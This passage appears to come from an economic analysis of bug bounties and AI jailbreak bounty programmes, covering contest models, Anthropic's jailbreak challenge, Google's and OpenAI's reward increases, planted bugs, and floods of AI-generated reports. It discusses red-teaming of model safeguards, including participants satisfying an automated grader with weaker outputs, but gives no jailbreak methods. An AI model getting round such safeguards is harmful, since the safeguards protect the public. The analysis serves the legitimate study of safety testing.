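The estimates of hours are weak evidence in themselves. Sharma and colleagues inferred them from usage logs instead of timing participants. They divided the logs into blocks of equal length, counted the blocks in which each participant sent at least one query, and multiplied that count by the block length. They chose the block length that best reproduced the total hours that 69 participants had reported in the survey. Anthropic paid $50 per response and told people that the payment didn't depend on the hours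 they reported. People may still have exaggerated, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this could make their total too high.

The paper gives a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours, which works out to a payment of about $13 to $29 an hour. Sharma and colleagues checked the method by repeatedly fitting it to 45 of the respondents and predicting the total for the other 24. The usual statistical range was far too narrow, and they had to widen it to almost the full spread of their simulations before it contained the reported total 90% of the time. Because that total was a sum of self-reports, the check would not reveal a tendency to exaggerate shared by all the respondents.

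Participants also spent some of the hours satisfying the grader rather than defeating the safeguard. An automated grader counted a question as answered if the output scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer. Many of the best-scoring reports met this standard with outputs that covered enough of the expected topics but would have been much less useful to someone trying to cause harm. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the evaluation was the weakest part of the system and that participants had found it. Participants work towards whatever the organiser pays for, so if the scoring rule was easier to beat than the safeguard, a count of hours overstates how hard they tested the safeguard.

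### Why people spent more than the prize

Errors in the estimated hours are unlikely to explain the whole excess. At $50 an hour, effort in the public challenge would have cost $30,000 only if the true total were 600 hours, a sixth of the estimate. Even the wide interval for the invited programme stays within a factor of about 1.6 of its central figure.

The assumed $50 an hour is more doubtful. If participants valued their time at about $8 an hour, their effort cost no more than the posted prizes. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, reported that the vast majority of researchers on HackerOne work part time and that 27% are full-time students. But $8 is low even for a student skilled enough to make progress on this task, and at $20 an hour the effort would still have cost about two and a half times the posted prizes.

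Some participants started before Anthropic had offered any money, so they clearly wanted something else as well. HackerOne credits its researchers with curiosity and a "relentless pursuit of finding flaws", but it sells access to them, so it has reason to describe them that way. Sridhar and Ng suggest that people also look for bugs to gain status among other hackers, impress employers or start a career in consulting. Anthropic published the winners' names, which would have helped with all three.

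The evidence on publicity is mixed, however. HackerOne has found that companies attract far more interest once they start disclosing the vulnerabilities reported to them. But when Sridhar and Ng measured companies' prominence by their Twitter followers, they found that it made almost no difference to the number of valid reports. A company at the 75th percentile received only 0.09 more valid reports a month than one at the 25th, while the median programme received four. A one-week contest with named winners may well offer more publicity than a routine bug report to a famous company.

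In the contest models, a benefit that only winners get, such as fame, adds to the prize. To account for $185,000 of effort, that benefit would have to be worth about $155,000 on top of the cash, which seems a lot for finishing a week-long challenge. Enjoyment lowers the cost of each hour, even for those who win nothing. Someone who could earn $50 an hour elsewhere but gets $42 worth of enjoyment from an hour of jailbreaking gives up only $8.

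People may also have misjudged their chances. A participant who spends eleven hours, valued at $50 an hour, needs about a 1.8% chance of winning the full $30,000 to break even. With 339 people competing, the average chance was about 0.3%. These probabilities differ sixfold, but few people could tell them apart by intuition, especially when nobody knew how many others were taking part. In Tullock's model with r = 1, someone who expected 53 equally good rivals would choose to spend about eleven hours. Participants could therefore have spent this much without overrating their own ability, if they underestimated the number of rivals.

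Laboratory experiments can measure overspending when fame and job prospects are not at stake. In Millner and Pratt's experiment with r = 1, spending was only 12% above the formula's prediction, far too little to explain Anthropic's figures. The most likely explanation is some combination of participants placing a low value on their time, enjoying the work, and misjudging their odds. Anthropic could have learned more by asking participants what they thought their chances were.

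### What happened when Google paid more

Economists measure responses to price as an elasticity, the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price. The contest models imply that effort has an elasticity of 1 when the group of rivals is fixed. Bounty data usually record reports rather than hours, and the elasticity of reports can be below 1 even if the models are right, because doubling the hours may not double the number of bugs found.

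Google raised the rewards in its main vulnerability programme in July 2024, having barely changed them since 2013. The top reward went from $31,337 to $101,010. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after. They excluded duplicates and anything linked to special grants or live events, which left 957 bugs from 487 researchers. They ended the study period at the end of 2024 because, in 2025, other companies raised their rewards and AI tools for finding bugs became common.

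The number of bugs rose about 37%, from 35.4 to 48.3 a month, while the average payment per bug rose 177%, from about $1,507 to $4,175. Dividing the first increase by the second gives an elasticity of 0.21, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.45.

The higher rewards may not have caused even this modest increase. Wang and colleagues fitted separate trends to the months before and after the change and found a jump of about 10 bugs a month between them, but the interval ran from a fall of 8 to a rise of 28. When they excluded bugs in Google's cloud products, the total didn't rise. Google launched a separate cloud programme in October 2024, and the publicity may have brought in some of the extra reports. But a large grant in December drew top researchers away from ordinary work on the other products, which could have hidden a real increase there.

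The evidence is stronger for some valuable bugs, though it depends on how one defines them:

| Type of bug | Bugs a month before | Bugs a month after | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| "High merit" reports | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Tier 0 (the most sensitive targets) | 0.3 | 3.3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

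High-merit reports are those that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional. Google received 28 in the six months after the increase, compared with 27 in the previous 18 months. The central estimate implies that the number of these reports grew faster than the payments for them, but the interval also includes a fairly weak response. Some of the growth may have come from researchers documenting their finds better because the reward was larger.

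The Tier 0 increase looks so large partly because it starts from about six bugs in 18 months. Wang and colleagues also come closest to showing cause and effect here, with a statistically significant jump at the date of the change. But the published reward table had no column called Tier 0 until July 2024, so part of the increase could reflect how reviewers classified bugs. The elasticity measured by severity, which describes the attack and not its target, is hardly different from that for bugs in general.

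All these elasticities use the average payment as the price, but that average can rise either because Google pays more for the same bug or because researchers send in better bugs. In two Google programmes whose reward tables did not change, the average payment still rose 76%. If better bugs account for part of the 177% increase in the main programme, the true price rise was smaller and the true elasticity is higher than 0.21.

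The extra reports came from relatively few people. The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but several who joined after the increase were unusually productive, and veterans shifted towards the most valuable targets. Wang and colleagues suggest there are two kinds of researchers. Professionals treat bounties as income and go where the pay is best, while incidental finders come across bugs while using a product and report them if the reward is worth the trouble. The data fit this account but don't cover researchers' occupations or their work for other companies. In the simplest contest model, by contrast, all rivals are alike and respond equally.

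A low elasticity makes extra reports expensive for an organiser. Judging by the averages, Google's monthly payments rose by about $148,000 for 13 more bugs, or roughly $11,500 for each additional bug. Most of the extra money went to higher payments for bugs that Google might have received anyway. Whether the increase was worth it depends on the few very serious bugs.

### Why a lower estimate can also be right

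Sridhar and Ng found that the number of valid reports on HackerOne has an elasticity of only 0.1 to 0.2 with respect to bounty size. They used more than 3,800 monthly observations of bounty programmes from August 2014 to January 2020, covering over 50,000 valid reports. In their main estimates, doubling a programme's average bounty is associated with about half an extra valid report a month, an increase of roughly 13% for the median programme, which receives four.

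This estimate comes from ordinary price differences, not a sudden increase like Google's. Sridhar and Ng adjusted statistically for reverse causation in the number of new programmes and the time companies took to fix bugs, but not in the bounty. They also had no measure of bug severity. Severe bugs earn more and are harder to find, so a month with a high average bounty may well have few reports. This would hide some of the response to price, and Sridhar and Ng say their estimate is probably too low.

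For reports as a whole, the results largely agree, as Google's 0.21 is barely above the HackerOne range. The response was stronger for Google's high-merit and Tier 0 bugs, but these are too rare to move the total much. High-merit reports tripled, but this added only about three bugs a month to a programme that was already receiving 35.

The supply of easy bugs may also be limited. Sridhar and Ng found that programmes at the 75th percentile of age received about 2.6 fewer reports a month than those at the 25th. If people have already found most of the simple flaws, higher pay won't produce many more of them, but it can persuade someone to spend weeks on a difficult target that was not worth the effort before. The supply of difficult bugs may run down too. Google's counts of Tier 0 and high-merit bugs tapered off later in 2025, although Wang and colleagues caution that much else had changed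 by then.

HackerOne's programme managers told Sridhar and Ng that beginners care least about price because they want experience and exposure, while the best researchers care more because they have other offers. The average response to price across all researchers is therefore a poor guide to how the people an organiser most wants to attract will respond. According to figures Sridhar and Ng cite, the top 7% of researchers accounted for nearly 40% of valid submissions.

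A universal jailbreak is probably more like Google's rare, valuable bugs than the average report, since it takes skill and sustained work to find. If so, a larger reward might draw considerably more effort than the overall elasticities suggest. This is only an analogy, however, because neither dataset measures jailbreaks. A programme that receives at most one universal jailbreak a year can't estimate an elasticity from its reports, so it would have to record hours or attempts.

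### OpenAI's November 2026 increase

On November 2, 2026, OpenAI announced higher rewards for security flaws in its software. Help Net Security reported that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings had more than quadrupled on average. The maximum base reward for exceptional findings stayed at $100,000, the level OpenAI had set when it raised its top award from $20,000 (ITPro, *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*). New bonuses account for the other $72,000 of the much-quoted $172,000 maximum.

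Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* explains how they combine. A flaw in a recently launched feature multiplies the base by 1.30, and a high-quality report multiplies it by 1.15. The maximum of $171,925 implies a further multiplier of 1.15 for researchers in the highest of five loyalty tiers. OpenAI presents the maximum as an illustration and has not said that anyone has earned it.

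The increase is larger for more ordinary critical flaws. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* gives an example in which the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577. Without the three bonuses, it would be $30,000, still more than four times the old reward. The change therefore benefits regulars who work on new features most, though newcomers also gain a lot.

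Each bonus rewards a different kind of effort. The bonus for new features directs researchers to code that others have had less time to examine, and the bonus for quality makes it worth spending longer on a report after finding the flaw. The loyalty bonus gives people a reason to keep working on OpenAI's products instead of a competitor's, so some of the extra reports OpenAI receives may replace reports to other companies. OpenAI is also applying the new rates to reports it had not yet paid for and topping up bounties from the previous 30 days. Those payments can't have increased the effort behind the earlier finds, though they may affect what researchers expect in future.

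Nobody has yet published evidence of how researchers responded. If they responded as Google's researchers did, an average price increase of 300% would bring roughly 60% more reports, and the rarest and most valuable reports could increase much more. This estimate is a crude extrapolation from a smaller price change, and it treats posted midpoints as actual payments.

A before-and-after comparison will be harder to interpret than Google's was. AI tools now help people find real flaws, but they also produce many bad reports, which led the open-source project curl to end its bounty in January 2026. OpenAI is also using its own models to look for flaws, and it announced a joint security effort with the firm Cathedral Systems alongside the new rewards. If that work removes bugs before outsiders find them, the number of reports could fall even as researchers search harder.

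The November increase covers only software flaws. For jailbreaks, the closest price changes are OpenAI's July increase in its biosafety reward and Anthropic's increases since its invited programme. Testing the models' prediction about effort would require data on the hours people spent before and after these increases, which neither company has published.

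## How many people search, and what that does to the chance of a find

The contest models so far take the number of rivals as given, but researchers first decide whether to take part. Anthropic invited 405 people to its private jailbreak programme and counted only 183 of them as active. Only people who search can find anything, and their number, s, can be much smaller than the number invited, n.

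### Who decides to search

*Crowdsearch* models people as choosing only whether to search. Gersbach and colleagues defend this yes-or-no choice by arguing that a search often has a large fixed cost and that people who start usually make a full effort.

The organiser invites n people. Each knows their own cost of searching, but only the distribution of everyone else's. Anyone who searches finds the vulnerability with probability q, independently of the others. If several people find it, the organiser pays the prize, V, to one of them at random, which is the same as assuming each finder is equally likely to have been first.

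Everyone who searches has the same chance of winning, so the decision depends only on cost. There must be a threshold, c*, such that people with lower costs search and people with higher costs don't. Let F(c*) be the probability that a person's cost is at or below the threshold. Each invited person then searches and succeeds with probability qF(c*), and coverage, the probability that at least one of them finds the vulnerability, is

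coverage = 1 − (1 − qF(c*))^n

On average nF(c*) people search. One of them wins whenever somebody finds the vulnerability, so each searcher's chance of winning is coverage divided by nF(c*). Someone whose cost is exactly c* expects to break even, which gives the indifference condition:

c* = V × coverage / (nF(c*))

A larger prize or an easier search raises the cost threshold below which people join the search. Inviting more people lowers this threshold, because each person expects more rivals.

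### Why an unlimited crowd can still miss the vulnerability

Gersbach and colleagues calculated coverage for two crowds that differ only in their costs. In dollars, with a prize of $20,000 and a 50% chance of success for each searcher, their results are:

| People invited | Coverage if costs run from $0 to $20,000 | Coverage if costs run from $5,000 to $25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 48% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 74% |
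| 1,000 | 99.99% | 79.0% |
| 2,000 | 99.99% | 79.4% |
| No limit | 100% | 79.7% |

When searching costs everyone at least $5,000, searchers can together expect to win at most $20,000, so a group of more than four would lose money on average. Only about 3.2 people search on average, even if the organiser invites millions, and about one time in five nobody finds anything. Extra invitations mostly replace high-cost searchers with others whose costs are nearer the $5,000 minimum.

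The other crowd includes people who find searching almost no burden, perhaps because they enjoy it or want the reputation. As more people are invited, the number of such people grows without limit and the chance of a find approaches certainty. Some participants in Anthropic's public challenge started before it offered any money, so such people exist. But in the model, they are as likely to succeed as everyone else. If people who search for fun have no real chance against a strong safeguard, inviting more of them does not make a find more likely.

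The limit is easiest to see when every searcher has the same cost. Suppose the prize is $25,000, searching costs $1,000, and each searcher has a 10% chance of finding a vulnerability that exists. With s searchers, the chance that at least one finds it (coverage) is 1 − 0.9^s, and each searcher's expected prize is $25,000 × (1 − 0.9^s) / s. A lone searcher expects $2,500. With 22 searchers, each expects about $1,024, just enough to cover the cost. A 23rd would reduce that to $991, so everyone would lose money on average.

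Under free entry, researchers keep joining until the next one would expect a loss, so entry therefore stops at 22 searchers. Coverage is 90%, whether 50 people are eligible or 50,000. Together the searchers spend $22,000 to compete for an expected prize of about $22,500 (the $25,000 prize multiplied by the 90% chance that somebody wins it), so as a group they keep almost nothing. Some will find the vulnerability but go unpaid because somebody else found it first.

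This assumes that people can tell when 22 others have already started. If the members of a very large crowd decide independently, the number of searchers still averages about 22, but it varies by chance and coverage is slightly lower, at 89%. To raise coverage from 90% to 99%, the organiser would need 44 searchers and a prize of at least $44,400, which is almost 80% larger than the prize needed for 90%.

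### How more invitations can lower coverage

Inviting one more person adds a possible searcher but makes everyone else less willing to search. The first effect is usually larger, but Gersbach and colleagues found cases in which coverage falls.

In one of their examples, most people's costs are close to the value of the prize. With a $20,000 prize, half of them have costs above $19,300. Anyone who searches is certain to succeed. If the organiser invites two people, each searches when their cost is below about $18,300, which happens 17% of the time, and the chance of a find is 31.1%. If the organiser invites four, the threshold falls to about $17,700. Enough people have costs between the two thresholds that each now searches only 8% of the time. The chance of a find drops to 29.2% and does not get back to 31.1% until the organiser invites nine people.

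A very large prize can have the same effect when costs are evenly spread, because two people may both be almost certain to search, and adding a third makes each less likely to. In the paper's example, coverage falls only from 99.99% to 99.2%, which would rarely matter.

Both examples assume that every searcher succeeds. Gersbach and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, coverage always rises with the number of invitations if each searcher's chance of success, q, is low enough. When costs are spread evenly from zero upwards, their condition rules out a fall in coverage for any q up to 71%. When costs are bunched near the prize, as in the $20,000 example, it rules out a fall only for q up to about 9%. Universal jailbreaks are hard to find, so an organiser looking for one has less reason to worry that more invitations will reduce coverage than an organiser looking for simple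 software bugs.

Paying an expert to search can also discourage a crowd. Suppose the organiser adds to the two-person example an expert who always searches, competes for the same prize and succeeds 11% of the time. Coverage falls from 31.1% to 29.2%, as it would if the organiser had invited a third person. An expert certain to succeed would raise it to 100%. A company that already has an internal team looking for jailbreaks therefore can't assume that the team's chance of success adds to the crowd's.

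Gersbach and colleagues showed that admitting only people with a high chance of success can also raise or lower coverage. These people search more often because they are willing to bear higher costs, but the overall effect depends on how many people the rule excludes and how strongly the rest respond.

### Planting a vulnerability to attract searchers

An organiser with a limited budget may be able to attract more people by planting a vulnerability of its own. *Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes* (2023), an earlier version of *Crowdsearch*, suggested doing this with some probability. In *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024) worked out when it would benefit the organiser.

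Researchers may hesitate to search because a real vulnerability may not exist or may be too hard to find. The organiser can remove both worries by planting a bug that is easy to find. The planted bug has no value to the organiser, but people searching for it may also find a real one.

One planted bug is enough, because its only purpose is to make searching pay better on average, and each dollar of prize money does this best when it goes to the bug that people are most likely to find. Splitting the money among several planted bugs of different difficulty would move some of it to bugs that people are more likely to miss.

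A numerical example from the paper, converted to dollars, has two researchers whose search costs are spread evenly between $0 and $20,000. A real bug exists half the time, and each researcher who searches has a 50% chance of finding it. A find is worth $40,000 to the organiser, which has $10,000 for prizes. If the organiser offers the full $10,000 for the real bug, researchers search when their cost is below about $2,400. If a bug exists, they find it 12% of the time, and the organiser's expected gain after paying the prize is about $1,760. By the paper's formulas, the organiser could instead offer about $6,800 for the real bug and $3,200 for a planted one that every searcher finds. Researchers would then search when their cost is below about $4,400, the chance of finding a real bug if one exists would rise to 21%, and the organiser's expected gain after prizes would rise to about $2,220.

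In this example, planting a bug helps only if the budget is below about $18,800. With more money, the real prize alone could attract the ideal number of people. In general, a planted bug is more useful when real bugs are likely to exist and valuable to find, or when the budget is small.

If nobody finds the planted bug, researchers may suspect that it never existed. The organiser could ask a notary to confirm beforehand that the bug exists, or publish a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope that the organiser can open later but can't alter. A zero-knowledge proof could show at the start that the bug exists without revealing where it is, although this is still difficult for practical software.

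Planted bugs could also help with triage. Someone who reports one has shown that they examined the system, so the organiser could read their other reports first. Reports of planted bugs would also show how many people searched and how far they got, which would help the organiser interpret a long period without real finds.

The weak point of planting bugs is the assumption that one search covers real and planted bugs alike. If every searcher finds the planted bug, its reward becomes a raffle among all participants. Researchers might do just enough work to find that bug and then stop, so the organiser would pay for participation without getting much real searching. In a jailbreak contest, the organiser would also have to build a weakness into a test copy of the model and make sure the released version doesn't have it.

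### Too many searchers, or too few

Whether 22 searchers are too many depends on W, the value of the find to the organiser. Each search uses up $1,000 of somebody's time, and an extra search helps only if it succeeds when all the others would have failed. The searcher who brings the total to s therefore adds an expected benefit of

q(1 − q)^(s−1) × W

The efficient number is the largest s for which this is at least $1,000. The table gives it for three values of W.

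| Value of a find, W | Efficient number of searchers | Coverage with that number | Free entry with a $25,000 prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 9 | 61% | 13 too many |
| $100,000 | 22 | 90% | The right number |
| $500,000 | 38 | 98% | 16 too few |

Extra searchers can be wasteful for the same reason as extra hours of effort. When 22 people search, each has about a 4.1% chance of winning the prize, but the last one to join raises coverage by only 1.1 percentage points. That person takes the other 3 points from rivals' chances of winning, an effect economists call business stealing.

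An organiser that values a find at $25,000 would have no reason to offer $25,000 for it. A prize of about $14,700 would attract nine searchers and leave the organiser with an expected gain of $6,300. Gersbach and colleagues derived the best prize for a very large crowd whose lowest cost is c:

V = Wc × ln(Wq/c) / (Wq − c)

With c at $1,000 and q at 10%, this gives a prize of about $15,300 when a find is worth $25,000 and $25,600 when it is worth $100,000. Either prize attracts roughly the efficient number of people, so an organiser that sets its prize well doesn't also need to cap entry. Competition among researchers removes their profits, so the organiser's expected payment covers the whole cost of the search, which gives the organiser the right incentive to avoid waste.

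The result holds only if W includes the benefit to everyone. A universal jailbreak could harm people unconnected to the developer. If a find is worth $100,000 to the developer but $500,000 to society, the developer will choose a prize that attracts 22 people when 38 would be better.

### The case for limiting entry

The classic argument for admitting fewer people comes from research on innovation tournaments. In *Digging for Golden Carrots*, Taylor (1995) analysed a tournament in which firms pay to enter and again for each attempt at an innovation, and the best result wins. When many firms enter, each has so little chance of winning that it makes few attempts. In *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, Fullerton and McAfee (1999) found that in a broad class of tournaments the sponsor does best with only two contestants, and proposed an auction to select the strongest two.

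In a Tullock contest with r = 1, an organiser can get more useful effort for the same net cost by admitting fewer people and charging them to enter, because fewer people have to learn the system. Suppose each researcher must spend $1,000 learning it before their effort counts. With a $20,000 prize and free entry, four people take part and together supply $15,000 of useful effort, besides the $4,000 they spend learning the system. If the organiser instead admitted two people, charged each $8,000 and offered a $36,000 prize, its net cost would still be $20,000, but it would get $18,000 of useful effort.

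An organiser can sometimes increase total effort by excluding the strongest contestant. *Rigging the Lobbying Process* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1993) calls this the exclusion principle. In the earlier all-pay example, replacing an ordinary researcher with a star reduced total effort by a quarter.

These arguments are weaker when the aim is coverage. They rest on the assumption that one person's effort can replace another's, but a star may be the only person able to find a particular jailbreak. If the star were barred, nobody would find it, however hard the others worked. Two people who work long hours may also run out of ideas, while ten who work less may each try something different.

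In the equal-cost example, where everyone who searches puts in the same effort, limiting entry only reduces coverage. If the organiser values a find at $100,000, offers $25,000 and admits only nine people, coverage falls from 90% to 61%. The excluded researchers save $13,000 in search costs, but the organiser's expected gain drops by about $21,700. In this model, a cap helps the organiser only if dealing with the extra people would cost more than that drop.

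### Racing against attackers

So far, this section has considered only searches by researchers. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026) models a race between n expert researchers and m attackers to find a severe bug in ordinary software. If a researcher finds it first, the vendor pays a bounty and the researcher also gains reputation. If an attacker finds it first, the attacker profits and the vendor suffers a much larger loss.

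In this model, someone always finds the bug, so a bounty only changes who is likely to find it first. If n researchers and m attackers all make the same effort, a researcher wins with probability n/(n + m). Anyone who works harder than their average rival has more than an equal chance of being first. A larger bounty makes researchers work harder, so they beat the attackers more often.

Let L be the vendor's loss if an attacker wins, G the attacker's gain and R the value of the researcher's reputation. If effort costs both sides the same, the vendor's best bounty is

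½(L + G − R) − k(m + n)(m + n − 1) / (2mK)

where k measures the cost of effort and K is the probability that a severe bug remains when the vendor releases the software. Each extra dollar that attackers could earn raises the best bounty by 50 cents, and each extra dollar's worth of reputation lowers it by 50 cents. AI tools that help attackers more than researchers would also raise it. But if the attackers' advantage becomes too large, the bounty needed to offset it is no longer worth paying.

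Gal-Or and colleagues also calculated how many experts a private programme should invite. Their formula gives about five experts for ten attackers and about 50 for 100, or roughly half the number of attackers. Beyond that point, inviting another expert does more harm than good, because researchers who see little chance of winning put in less effort. The formula depends only on the number of attackers, which a vendor rarely knows, and leaves out the difficulty of the bug and the variation in experts' skills. It is therefore more useful for illustrating the trade-off than for setting the size of a programme.

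The race also fits software better than jailbreaks. Gal-Or and colleagues assume that an attack usually alerts the vendor, which then fixes the bug and ends the race. A developer may not notice someone using a jailbreak in private, and many people could use the same one for months. The developer's loss could keep growing after an attacker wins the race, which would strengthen the case for a large bounty.

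### When entry costs almost nothing

AI tools make searching cheaper, which should raise coverage. In the equal-cost example, where a find is worth $100,000, if the cost of searching fell from $1,000 to $100, the best prize would fall from about $25,600 to $4,700. Coverage would rise from 90% to 99% because many more people could afford to search.

This happens only if the cheaper searches are as likely to succeed. Under free entry with a large crowd, coverage depends on qV/c, a lone searcher's expected prize divided by the cost of searching. Suppose a tool cuts the cost from $1,000 to $10 but also cuts the chance of success from 10% to 0.1%. The ratio is still 2.5 and coverage is still about 89%, but about 2,230 people search instead of 22. If each of them submits the tool's output and the organiser spends $100 checking each report, the total cost of checking rises from $2,200 to $223,000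 with no improvement in coverage.

The 2,230 searches may not be independent either. In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026), Kara Sprague, the chief executive, argued that adding models, especially ones trained on similar data, doesn't provide the same variety as adding people. She has a commercial interest in saying this, but the point is sound. If thousands of people run the same model on the same target, they may all miss the same things, and coverage could be far below 89%.

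Senders have little reason to check their own reports when the organiser will do it for free. If sending a report costs $1 and the prize is $25,000, a report is worth sending if it has more than a 1 in 25,000 chance of being right. If a find is worth $100,000 to the organiser before paying the prize, and each check costs $100, the organiser would rather not receive reports with less than about a 1 in 750 chance of being right.

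A small charge could close this gap. If sending a report cost about $33, nobody would gain by sending one with less than a one-in-750 chance of winning $25,000. A deposit of the same size, which the organiser keeps only if the report is invalid, would discourage the same reports without costing honest finders anything, as long as triage never makes a mistake.

Reports have increased on several platforms. According to *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026), HackenProof, a bounty platform for cryptocurrency projects, received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter of 2026, 2.4 times as many as in December 2025. Its rival Immunefi reported a 136% increase over the first nine months of 2026, and HackerOne reported a 22% increase from the second quarter to the third. These totals include genuine finds, invalid reports and duplicates. HackerOne's payouts to researchers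 rose by 26% in the first half of 2026, so the extra reports can't all have been worthless.

Sprague expects routine bugs of medium severity to earn less, because automated tools make them easy to find and more people compete to report each one. The entry model predicts the same when searching takes less effort. She expects findings that need more judgement to hold or gain value. OpenAI's reward increases in November 2026 are consistent with this for severe flaws, but they also covered medium ones.

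### Pauses, deposits and caps

Some organisers have stopped paying, as curl did in January 2026. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) reports that curl's maintainer had recognised months earlier that even reducing the reward would drive away some highly skilled researchers. HackerOne has also paused the Internet Bug Bounty, which pooled money from several companies to reward people for finding flaws in widely used open-source software.

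Google followed on October 1, 2026, when its bounty for open-source software, which covers projects such as Go and Angular, stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities. Google said the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). In March, it had warned of a surge in AI-generated reports (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). The pause is narrower than some headlines implied, because Google still accepts some of these reports through its cloud programme and separately rewards people for improving the security of its open-source projects. It has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

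Others have kept paying but added rules that make it harder to submit a report. Oyama and colleagues list many of these rules, and Ng describes the more recent ones at HackerOne and Firedancer, which develops software for the Solana cryptocurrency network.

| Organiser or platform | Rule | What it can cost an honest researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Immunefi | New members may send one report every 24 hours until they earn a payment | Delay, if they have several finds |
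| Code4rena | Members with a weak record may send fewer reports | Finds they can't submit in time |
| Cantina | Each report needs a deposit, which the platform keeps for spam and refunds for honest mistakes | The deposit, if triage misjudges the report |
| Sherlock | Members must reach a minimum number and share of valid reports before they can collect payment | Payment for their early finds |
| GitHub | Each report must include a working demonstration | Time spent building one |
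| Node.js | Newcomers without a record on HackerOne can't submit | Any chance of payment |
| HackerOne | Researchers must verify their identity | Anonymity |
| Firedancer | Each report considered for a bounty costs one SOL, a unit of cryptocurrency that the sender must destroy | The SOL, even if the report is a valid duplicate |

Oyama and colleagues describe a triage mistake in which the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys and earned nothing, because the reviewers wanted a proof that would have required breaking into a system. If honest researchers expect such mistakes, even a refundable deposit makes searching less attractive.

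Platforms are also automating the checks. HackenProof says AI handles 70% of its triage without human help and that it hopes to reach 85% by the end of 2026. Immunefi has introduced a tool that can warn researchers about a duplicate before they send the report, and HackerOne uses AI agents to close obvious spam and duplicates. If these tools are accurate, they reduce the organiser's costs without making an honest researcher's work harder.

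### What barriers cost the organiser

A rule that deters people who submit careless reports may also deter experts, while attackers never have to follow it. Oyama and colleagues added this problem to the model of a race between researchers and attackers. Researchers must give up time, money or privacy to take part in a bounty, and experts join only until the expected profit from searching no longer makes up for what they give up. The vendor also pays for triage in proportion to how much the experts search.

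In the main example, raising the cost of taking part from 0.1285 to 0.1750 in the model's units reduces the number of experts from 25.81 to 8.79. Those who remain each work about 17% harder because they face fewer rivals, but total search effort still falls by 60%, so attackers win more often. Oyama and colleagues chose the increase in cost to produce a fall of this size, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and don't predict how many people a real deposit would deter.

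Whether the barrier helps the vendor depends on its triage burden, the cost of triage per unit of search effort. If triage is free, the barrier raises the vendor's total costs from 13.10 to 14.28, because attacks do more damage and there are no triage costs to save. At a triage burden of 0.4, the barrier lowers total costs from 16.80 to 15.75. It starts to lower them at a burden of about 0.211. This threshold is higher for vendors with more to lose from an attack, so they have more reason to avoid barriers. It is 0.118 for a vendor that would lose a third as much as this one, and 0.849 for a vendor that would lose over three times as much.

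These results assume that the vendor leaves its bounty unchanged. If it adjusts the bounty after the rule changes, the barrier never increases its profit in the main example, because a vendor that wants fewer researchers can lower the bounty instead. In one case with a triage burden of 0.20, the vendor does best by raising its bounty from 17.34 to 19.67, but the number of experts still falls from about 15 to 6, and its profit falls from 35.44 to 35.01.

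The platform may not notice the damage, because the average researcher appears to be doing better even though the group finds less. With the bounty unchanged, each remaining expert's chance of being first to a bug rises from 1.7% to 2.3%. An organiser can detect the change by tracking the total number of valid severe reports. Oyama and colleagues suggest a cautious test: the rule has helped if the money saved on bounties and triage exceeds the number of valid severe reports lost multiplied by the damage from one successful attack. If the savings are smaller, the result is unclear, because attackers may not find every bug that researchers have stopped reporting.

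The model's main omission is invalid reports, which deposits and caps exist to reduce, so it understates the benefit of barriers. A rule that stopped 2,000 worthless reports and discouraged one expert might be well worth having, but the model would include only the loss of the expert and the triage saved on that expert's own searching. The threshold of 0.211 also depends on invented values for the attackers' gains. With lower values, which made attackers less likely to be first, Oyama and colleagues found thresholds between 0.03 and 0.20, so barriers became worthwhile sooner.

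Invalid reports may be less of a problem for jailbreak programmes than for software bounties, because the organiser can check much of a claim by running the submitted input against a fixed set of questions. These checks can give wrong results, as Anthropic found with its automated grader, and somebody still has to decide whether a method that works is new. OpenAI and Anthropic require people to apply, which keeps the number of reports to triage manageable but may put off outsiders who find a jailbreak by chance.

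## When several people find the same thing

Before paying for a working method, an organiser has to decide whether someone else has already reported it. Researchers can overlap in several ways. They duplicate a search when they look in the same place in the same way, even if nobody finds anything. If two of them find the same vulnerability, the later report is a duplicate. Two reports may also describe attacks that look different but exploit the same weakness, so the organiser may pay for it twice.

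Duplicated search is the hardest kind of overlap to see from outside, because most searches fail and failed searches usually go unreported. Searching the same target twice isn't always wasteful. If one search has a 10% chance of finding an existing vulnerability, a second, independent search raises the chance of a find to 19%. If the second researcher repeats the first one's work, the chance stays at 10%.

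### How many duplicates to expect

In the earlier free-entry example, the prize is $25,000, a search costs $1,000 and has a 10% chance of success, and 22 people search. If the vulnerability exists, an average of 22 × 0.1, or 2.2 people, find it. At least one person finds it 90% of the time, and only the first report is new, so the organiser expects 0.9 new reports and 1.3 duplicates. In general,

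expected duplicates = sq − (1 − (1 − q)^s)

Now suppose all 22 people use the same tool, which has a 10% chance of finding the vulnerability for all of them and otherwise finds it for none. The average number of finders is still 2.2, but coverage falls to 10% and expected duplicates rise to 2.1.

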